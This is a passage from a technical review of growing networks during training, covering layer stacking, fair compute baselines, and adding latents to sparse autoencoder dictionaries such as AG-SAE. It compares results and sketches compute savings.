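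*Growing to See* (2026) reports that adding layers during training gave better results on later tasks with less compute for two kinds of vision model that learn from unlabelled images.

### Old and new units after a growth step

Yu and colleagues found that the size of the initial jump in loss after enlarging a network didn't predict the final result. Keeping the typical size of the values in each layer the same mattered more. *Landscape-Aware Growing* (2024) also argues against using an unchanged loss as the main guide when adding layers.

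Optimizers such as Adam and Muon keep running averages of past gradients, which can prevent copied units from becoming different from each other. Yu and colleagues found that copies stayed too similar when both kept the same averages or both restarted from zero. Resetting the averages only for the new units led to faster recovery and a lower final loss. Copied layers don't have this problem, because they are at different depths and receive different inputs. *UpLoop* (2026) therefore copies Adam's averages along with the layers.

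New and old units may also need different learning rates. By the middle of training, the learning rate has often fallen, so new units learn slowly and old ones adapt little to them. Raising the rate for all units helps them change but may disturb what the old ones have learned. Yu and colleagues raised it by 30% for the new units alone, which lowered the final loss in every setting they tested. *InfiX-V1* warmed up the learning rate again over 100 steps. The loss rose sharply after layers were added but fell below its previous level before the warm-up ended. It took much longer to recover after experts were added.

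In *Accelerated Training via Incrementally Growing Neural Networks using Variance Transfer*, Yuan, Savarese and Maire (2023) add new units in pairs whose contributions cancel at first, with a little noise to separate them. They give the units added at each stage their own learning rate, based on the size of those units' weights. On CIFAR-100, one of their grown networks reached 78.1% accuracy with 53% of the usual training compute, compared with 78.4% for a network trained at full size. Net2Net reached 76.5% with the same compute as the grown network.

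Freezing the old units is the simplest way to stop them drifting, but Liu and colleagues object that frozen units can't correct earlier mistakes. Chen and colleagues consider freezing unnecessary if the growth step leaves the network's output unchanged, because the old units then don't receive harmful gradients from untrained new ones. This protects the old units only at the start, and later training can still change their role. *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling for Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compromises by freezing the old layers while the new ones train, then training the whole network.

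### Gains under fairer comparisons

Some of the reported savings come from weak baselines. Networks usually perform best after the learning rate has fallen to almost zero. Suppose that a grown network finishes a fixed number of steps in 18 hours, while a full-size one needs 24. If we compare them at 18 hours, the full-size network's learning rate is still too high. A fair comparison would give the full-size network a schedule that also ends at 18 hours.

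*No Train No Gain* (Kaddour, Key and colleagues, 2023) made this correction for two language models, BERT and T5. The table shows how well T5 followed instructions after each training budget.

| Training time | Full size throughout | Layer stacking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 34.2 | 38.9 |
| 12 hours | 38.3 | 39.2 |
| 24 hours | 39.5 | 38.9 |

Stacking helped a lot with a short training budget but did slightly worse than the baseline with the longest one. Its training loss stayed lower than the baseline's, though the gap had almost closed by 24 hours. *Curriculum-Guided Layer Scaling* also found that, with equal compute, growth alone did about as well as ordinary training or worse on several tests. Growth worked better when the training data became more complex as the model grew.

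Another problem is whether to count the resources used to train the small network. Ma and colleagues leave them out of their main comparison because the small network may already exist, but report that growth is still worthwhile when they are included. *Recursive Block-Diagonal Coupling for Resource-Efficient Training of Vision Models* (2026) argues for always counting them, which makes the benefits of growth more moderate.

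The stacking experiments for *InfiX-V1* meet both objections. They include the compute used before growth and fully decay the learning rate for each budget. Their 20% saving is therefore more convincing than most earlier figures, though it was measured on training loss and in one family of models.

### Why cheaper training doesn't require a hierarchy

When the goal of growing a network is to save compute, the network only has to perform well at the end, and its old units can take on any role. But coarse-to-fine growth requires general units to stay general while new ones learn the details. Copying units doesn't ensure this, because a split can remove the general unit, as it does in a codebook. In the bump example, nothing remains at the original position.

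Cascade-correlation suits a hierarchy better, because it keeps the old units in place and trains each new one on the remaining error. However, a new unit can combine the outputs of all the earlier ones, so it may detect a more complex feature rather than a more specific one. Freezing the earlier units also preserves any mixture of features they learned.

GradMax is connected to coarse-to-fine learning. In the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, with squared error, the matrix $G$ is the negative of the input-output correlations that the network hasn't yet learned. If the network has learned only what all four items share, the leading singular vector of $G$ separates animal properties from plant properties, so GradMax would give the next unit that distinction. But like the network's own learning, GradMax prioritizes the strongest remaining distinction, which isn't necessarily the most general.

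## What happens when a feature dictionary is grown during training?

Researchers have rarely grown a feature dictionary during training, and each attempt covers only part of the idea. The closest attempt is the adaptive graph sparse autoencoder (AG-SAE) of Shen and colleagues, which adds latents where a learned hierarchy leaves part of an activation unexplained. However, it starts from dictionaries that already have thousands of latents. The Developing Autoencoder starts small and widens in stages, but it compresses images instead of finding a large set of sparse features. Other experiments each test one design choice, such as whether to freeze the old latents.

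### Inferring all of a latent's parents together

Shen and colleagues trained four SAEs on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents. Each one reconstructs the whole activation and trains in the ordinary way for its first 25,000 to 75,000 steps. AG-SAE then repeats a cycle:

1. Infer the parents of every latent.
2. Train the SAEs with an extra loss term that favours those links, while moving absorbed content from children back to their parents.
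3. Add latents where the residual keeps pointing in the same direction.
4. Infer all the parents again from the revised dictionary.

The cycle ends when at most 5% of latents change their parents and a measure of change in the latents' contributions falls to 10%.

A latent can have up to three parents, from any of the four SAEs. For each latent, the method narrows the search to 12 candidates, which can form 298 different sets of one, two or three, and it tests each set as a whole. All the parents in a set must fire together on at least 40% of the child's inputs, and the child must improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. The parents' combined contribution must also resemble the child's:

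$$S(c, P) = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert z_c d_c - \sum_{p \in P} z_p d_p \big\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert z_c d_c \rVert^2}.$$

Here $z$ and $d$ are a latent's value and direction, and the averages cover the inputs on which the child fires. A set of parents must score above 0, which is the score for having no parents, and higher than each of its subsets and every other set of the same size.

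Suppose half of "dog" has moved into the corgi latent. On a corgi, the dog latent contributes $0.5p$ and the corgi latent contributes $c + 0.5p$. The difference is $c$, so the score is 1 − 1/1.25 = 0.2, and "dog" scores higher than having no parent. But if the latents were clean, with contributions $p$ and $c$, the score would be 1 − 2 = −1, and the method would reject the link. AG-SAE therefore identifies a parent only if the child's direction overlaps with the parent's. It would also miss a dog latent that never fired on corgis, unless another of the four SAEs had a dog latent that did.

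To reverse absorption, the method splits each child's direction into a part along its parents and a remainder. In the example, the corgi latent's $c + 0.5p$ splits into $0.5p$, which belongs with the dog latent, and $c$, which belongs to the corgi latent. The reconstruction stays the same. The method trains the corgi latent's direction as this sum, so errors in the shared part also adjust the dog latent, but it doesn't overwrite the latents' values.

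When the residuals for a child and its parents share a main direction, AG-SAE tests on separate inputs whether adding this direction would reduce the error. It reuses an existing latent only if that latent has a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the direction and reduces the error. AG-SAE chooses a new latent's parents in the next round of inference, so the latent doesn't automatically join the parent-child link where it was found. This reduces the risk of making "French" a child of "dog" just because some texts about dogs are in French.

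### Results of the graph method

Shen and colleagues first used artificial data with 24 features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. A child feature could occur only when all its parents did. The researchers also listed 32 false links or incomplete parent sets that a method should reject, such as a grandparent in place of a parent.

| SAE | Features found (of 24) | Correct parent sets (of 24) | False answers rejected (of 32) |
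|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24 | 8 | – |
| Nested | 19 | 8 | – |
| Tree SAE | 10 | 8 | 28 |
| Linked SAEs of Luo and colleagues | 23 | 10 | 25 |
| AG-SAE | 24 | 24 | 32 |

The ordinary SAE stores no links, so it gets credit only for the eight features without parents. It still found every feature, so the test mainly shows how well AG-SAE infers links between latents that are already good. The data also suited the method, because related features had correlated directions. If each child had been perpendicular to its parents, the score above would have rejected the true links.

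Shen and colleagues compared the methods on Gemma 2 2B at the same dictionary sizes. They counted a link as valid if it passed three tests. The parents had to predict the child's contribution on new data better than rival sets did, the child had to add something to the reconstruction, and a language model had to judge that the parents' meanings covered the child's.

| SAE | Variance explained | Absorption | Valid links |
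|---|---|---|---|
| AG-SAE | 67.0% | 9.2% | 69.6% |
| Ordinary SAEs, linked afterwards | 66.8% | 51.4% | 40.6% |
| Nested | 68.0% | 12.7% | 25.4% |
| Linked SAEs of Luo and colleagues | 66.5% | 10.2% | 51.1% |
| Tree SAE | 66.3% | 5.1% | 18.8% |

L0 was about 50 for every method except Tree SAE, where it was 41. AG-SAE greatly reduced absorption compared with ordinary SAEs, but only slightly compared with nested ones. Its advantage in valid links was larger, although the first two tests closely resemble the rules it uses to choose links. The language model, whose judgements are more independent, accepted 77% of AG-SAE's links with one parent and 75% of those with several, compared with 69% and 58% for the best alternatives.

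In AG-SAE, one latent that fires on references to appellants in court cases has three parents, which fire on phrases about appeals, on the words "appeal" and "appellant", and on parties to a lawsuit. All three parents fired on 442 of the child's 484 tokens, and they fired together on only six other tokens. No single parent predicted where the child fired nearly as well, which supports testing parents as a set instead of testing each parent-child link separately. The close match also makes it unclear whether the child is a finer concept or only the combination of its parents, although adding it slightly reduced the reconstruction error.

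About 65% of the latents had neither parents nor children. Of the parent-child links, 28% had the parent in a larger SAE and the child in a smaller one, so smaller dictionaries don't always hold the more general concepts. A growing dictionary that let new latents become children but not parents would therefore be too restrictive.

### How little the dictionary grew

AG-SAE accepted 12,245 corrections for missing directions in its first cycle, 161 in the second and 12 in the fifth and last. These totals include both new and reused latents, which Shen and colleagues don't report separately. New latents fill unused places in the existing SAEs, and the method caps growth at 5% of the 30,720 latents, or 1,536. If the cap applies to these new latents, at least 10,700 of the first cycle's corrections must have reused existing ones. The final dictionary had 30,720 latents, the same number as the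 four SAEs had at the start.

The fall from 12,245 to 12 suggests that few gaps remained, but other causes may have contributed. Only two latents were inactive at the end, so the method had almost no room for new ones. The learning rate also fell from 0.0002 in the first cycle to 0.00003 in the fifth, which would make the dictionary more stable even if gaps remained.

None of the ablations (experiments that remove or isolate one part of a method) tests the added latents alone. In one, the researchers kept an ordinary dictionary fixed and compared two ways of inferring parents. When they chose links one at a time, 32% of the multi-parent sets passed the first two validity tests. Choosing whole sets raised this to 64%. Also updating the dictionary, with the extra loss, the correction of absorption and the added latents, raised it to 70%. Most of the improvement on this measure therefore came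 from choosing whole sets.

Another ablation applied the correction for absorption once to a fully trained SAE. The absorption score fell from 42% to 28%, with almost no change in reconstruction or L0. The correction resolved 71% of 15,306 cases of absorption.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the latents changed the language model's behaviour. For each letter of the alphabet, they took the latent that best identified words starting with it. Adding the latent's direction raised the model's score for that letter, relative to the other letters, by 4.79 with AG-SAE and 4.22 with an ordinary SAE. Removing it lowered the score by 3.91 and 3.23, respectively. Extra training doesn't explain the difference, because when the researchers continued from one checkpoint for 40,000 steps, AG-SAE strengthened both effects for 10 of 13 latents, while ordinary training did so for three. This comparison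 again tests the whole method, so it provides little evidence about the effect of growth.

### An autoencoder that starts small

*Developing Autoencoder* (Kong, Elpelt and colleagues, 2026) tested a more literal form of growth. The network compresses natural images through a narrow layer, the bottleneck, and then reconstructs them. The bottleneck starts with few units and gains more at intervals during training, so the network has to find a compact description of the images before it has room for detail.

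The idea comes from brain development. Kong (2024), in *Low-dimensional sensory representations early in development facilitate receptive field formation*, notes that brain activity in young ferrets starts with simple patterns and varies in more ways as they grow. In that earlier version of the experiment, starting with a smaller bottleneck made later learning faster. The units of an ordinary autoencoder responded to complex, fine patterns, while those of the one with the growing bottleneck learned both simple and complex patterns, some coarse and some fine.

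The 2026 study compared the growing autoencoder with an ordinary autoencoder and one whose weights started from the principal components of the data. The latter is a useful control because it starts with ordered patterns but doesn't grow. The growing autoencoder ordered its features better and activated fewer units at a time. Its bottleneck values were also more useful for classifying the images, and the units from the final growth step contributed most to this.

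That last result fits a coarse-to-fine account in which early units capture broad patterns that many classes share, and later units capture the details that distinguish those classes. Stopping early could therefore leave out the most useful features, because they may not be the ones that reduce reconstruction error most.

The Developing Autoencoder has a bottleneck, whereas an overcomplete SAE has more latents than the activation has dimensions and uses only a few at once. An SAE's sparsity constraint encourages absorption, in which a fine latent takes over a coarse latent's role. A bottleneck doesn't encourage this, so the early units can keep the order in which they formed. Once all the latents have been added, an ordinary SAE's loss treats early and late latents the same, so training can undo the order. A nested dictionary enforces the order until training ends.

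### When to add latents

The Developing Autoencoder grows on a schedule, but a dictionary can also grow in response to reconstruction error. *Metalearning* (2021) describes an older sparse-coding method that enlarges the dictionary whenever the error is too high, without recalculating the codes of earlier inputs. *Neurogenesis-Inspired Dictionary Learning* (2017) both adds and deletes entries, and reports the greatest benefit when the data change over time. An SAE may benefit less because it normally learns from a finished network, whose activations don't change. The method would be better suited to a dictionary that is updated while the network trains.

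Training each stage to convergence doesn't produce clean general latents. A small dictionary's best solution is already hedged, so longer training only brings its latents closer to the wrong directions. Short early stages would waste less compute on directions that have to change later, but they would still need to be long enough for the first latents to specialise. Otherwise, the growing dictionary would have no advantage over a full-size one with random weights.

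### Where to add them

One option is to train new latents on what the old dictionary fails to reconstruct. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) do this repeatedly in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*. They train one SAE, subtract its reconstruction from the activations, train another on the residual, and so on. Adding up the reconstructions is equivalent to using one large dictionary that contains all the latents. If the first SAE reconstructs the "dog" part of a corgi, the next one receives only $c$, the part that distinguishes a corgi from other dogs, and can learn it without including "dog". The drawback is that the SAEs must run one after another even after training, because each needs the previous one's residual.

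Gadgil and colleagues also tried averaging SAEs initialized with different random weights. They compared both kinds of ensemble with a single SAE that had as many latents and similar sparsity, and report that the ensembles reconstructed activations better and gave more consistent latents between runs. But the stages in the residual version are all the same size, and nothing requires the first stage to be more general than the later ones.

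AG-SAE searches for new latents more narrowly, in the residuals of inputs where a child latent and its parents fire. A new latent is therefore likely to belong near an existing branch. But most of AG-SAE's latents have no links, so it may overlook a missing feature that occurs mainly with unlinked latents.

A third option is to choose particular training data. *Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting* describes an experiment on a 512-latent SAE with a general latent for hyphens. The aim was to train a 4,096-latent SAE with a separate latent for hyphens that follow a word expressing a count, as in "multi-disciplinary" or "single-spaced". Training only on data that activated the hyphen latent usually produced this split, but training on all the data didn't do so reliably, even when the larger SAE started from the smaller one's weights. The experiment covers a single latent, so it is weak evidence,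 but it suggests that starting from a smaller SAE's weights doesn't by itself determine what new latents learn.

### How to start a new latent

Copying an old latent seems the safest start, because it needn't change the reconstruction. Suppose a latent has the value $z$ and direction $d$. We replace it with two copies that have the same direction and half the value, by halving the encoder's weights and offset. Their contribution is

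$$\tfrac{z}{2}\,d + \tfrac{z}{2}\,d = z\,d,$$

and their L1 penalty is $z/2 + z/2 = z$, so neither changes. But two latents now fire instead of one, so L0 rises by one on every input where the original fired.

An SAE with an L1 penalty can tolerate this, but under TopK the extra latent has to displace another. In the toy dictionary from the beginning, the word "corgi" gave the values animal 3.0, dog 1.5 and corgi 0.9, with $k = 3$. The table shows what happens if we copy one latent and keep $k$ the same, assuming the directions are perpendicular.

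| Latent copied | Values kept | Lost | Increase in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Animal 3.0, dog 1.5, corgi 0.9 | – | 0 |
| Animal | Animal 1.5, animal 1.5, dog 1.5 | Corgi 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Dog | Animal 3.0, corgi 0.9, dog 0.75 | Dog 0.75 | 0.56 |

Copying a strong latent pushes a weaker one out of the top $k$, and copying a weaker latent can push out one of its own copies. If we copied every latent, we would have to double $k$ to preserve the reconstruction. The copies would also need noise or unequal strengths to become different, as in Net2Net.

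Initializing a new latent along the main direction of the residual avoids these problems, because the latent then represents something the dictionary lacks. GradMax similarly initializes a new unit in the direction where the remaining error gives it the largest gradient. AG-SAE initializes its new latents along the residual and gives them a high threshold, so at first they fire only on the strongest cases and rarely displace other latents while still learning.

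How new latents are initialized may matter less than these arguments suggest. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) added 1,024 latents to a trained SAE to better represent United Nations debates. The SAE explained 77.0% of the variance in the debates when the new latents started as copies of those that fired most on the debates, and 77.4% when they started at random.

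### Whether to freeze the parents

As the hedging calculation showed, freezing a dog latent with the direction $0.96p + 0.29c$ leaves an error of 0.08 on ordinary dogs, which a new latent for $c$ can't remove. Training could remove it by adding a latent with the direction $-c$. The dog latent at 1.04 and the "not a corgi" latent at 0.30 would then reconstruct an ordinary dog perfectly, but this would use up a latent that fires on every ordinary dog only to cancel the $c$ component of the frozen dog latent.

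Koriagin and colleagues' experiments show when freezing helps. They trained the original SAE on general web text, then used a billion tokens of debates for each method.

| Method | Variance explained, general text | Variance explained, debates | L0 on debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 71.9% | 69.5% | 56 |
| Old latents frozen, new ones trained on the residual | 71.9% | 77.4% | 61 |
| Old latents frozen, random new ones in the same dictionary | 71.6% | 77.4% | 64 |
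| All latents trained further, none added | 51.5% | 85.0% | 50 |

Training all the latents gave by far the best result on the debates but ruined the SAE for general text. Koriagin and colleagues also tried mixing general text into this training, and report that their frozen version still offered a better balance. But this risk comes from a change in the data, and a growing dictionary can use the same data at every stage. Its old latents then have no new subject to adapt to at the expense of earlier subjects, so freezing them is less useful, except to protect against absorption once the parents are clean.

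AG-SAE keeps all its latents trainable, and even those already trained for tens of thousands of steps change a great deal. Its measure of change between cycles, which is 0 if every latent contributes exactly what it did before, reached 68% in the second cycle. If the contributions stayed the same size, this corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.53 between the old and new ones.

### How to share the sparsity budget

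A growth schedule must also set how many latents may fire as the dictionary expands. With a fixed $k$ for the whole dictionary, new latents compete with old ones, and when a specific latent absorbs its parent, another latent can fire in the parent's place. Koriagin and colleagues instead gave the new latents a separate budget. Their original SAE averaged 50 active latents per token in training, and the new latents added five. The new latents can't displace old ones, and they rarely fired on general text.

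A separate budget works particularly well when the parents are frozen, because including "dog" in the corgi latent then has no benefit. If the dog latent can still change, a separate budget isn't enough, because the corgi latent could take over "dog" and free a place in the old budget for another general latent.

The number of active latents then rises with each stage, which makes comparisons harder. On Russian text, adding five active latents per token raised the variance explained by one of Koriagin and colleagues' SAEs from 45.5% to 72.5%. The original SAE had learned mostly from English text, so much of this improvement must come from the Russian training data, but in a fair test the original would also have five more active latents. AG-SAE avoids this problem by keeping the target at 50 active latents for all of its SAEs throughout.

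### What growth could save

As an illustration, suppose that a dictionary spends a quarter of its training at each of four sizes, 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384, and that the cost per token is proportional to size. Compared with training at full size throughout, the total cost is

$$\frac{1}{4} \cdot \frac{2{,}048 + 4{,}096 + 8{,}192 + 16{,}384}{16{,}384} \approx 0.47.$$

Growth would therefore save 53%. However, half of the final latents would be added only for the last quarter of training. If that stage needed half of all the training, with the rest divided equally between the smaller sizes, the saving would fall to 35%. Growth would save nothing if the full-size stage had to be extended to 78% as many tokens as the full-size run.

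The calculation also leaves out the compute needed to run the language model to produce activations, which doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. If producing them took as much compute per token as training the full-size SAE, the first schedule would use 73% of the usual total instead of 47%. Storing the activations and reusing them for several dictionaries would reduce the compute spent on them per dictionary.

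The most important comparison is with nested training, which Bussmann and colleagues found takes about 50% longer than ordinary training. On that basis, the four-stage schedule would take about a third as long to train as a nested dictionary of the same final size. But the grown dictionary would have no protection against absorption, and adding a nested loss to provide it would lose part of the time saved.

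No published experiment seems to compare growth in stages with nested training at equal compute. Gadgil and colleagues used an ordinary SAE as their baseline. Shen and colleagues compared AG-SAE with a nested SAE given the same amount of training, but AG-SAE also differs in its links, loss and correction of absorption, and its total size didn't increase. A direct test would train a grown dictionary and a nested one to the same final size and L0, and include a third that grows while using the nested loss. It would need to measure both hedging and absorption, since a schedule that reduces one may increase the other.
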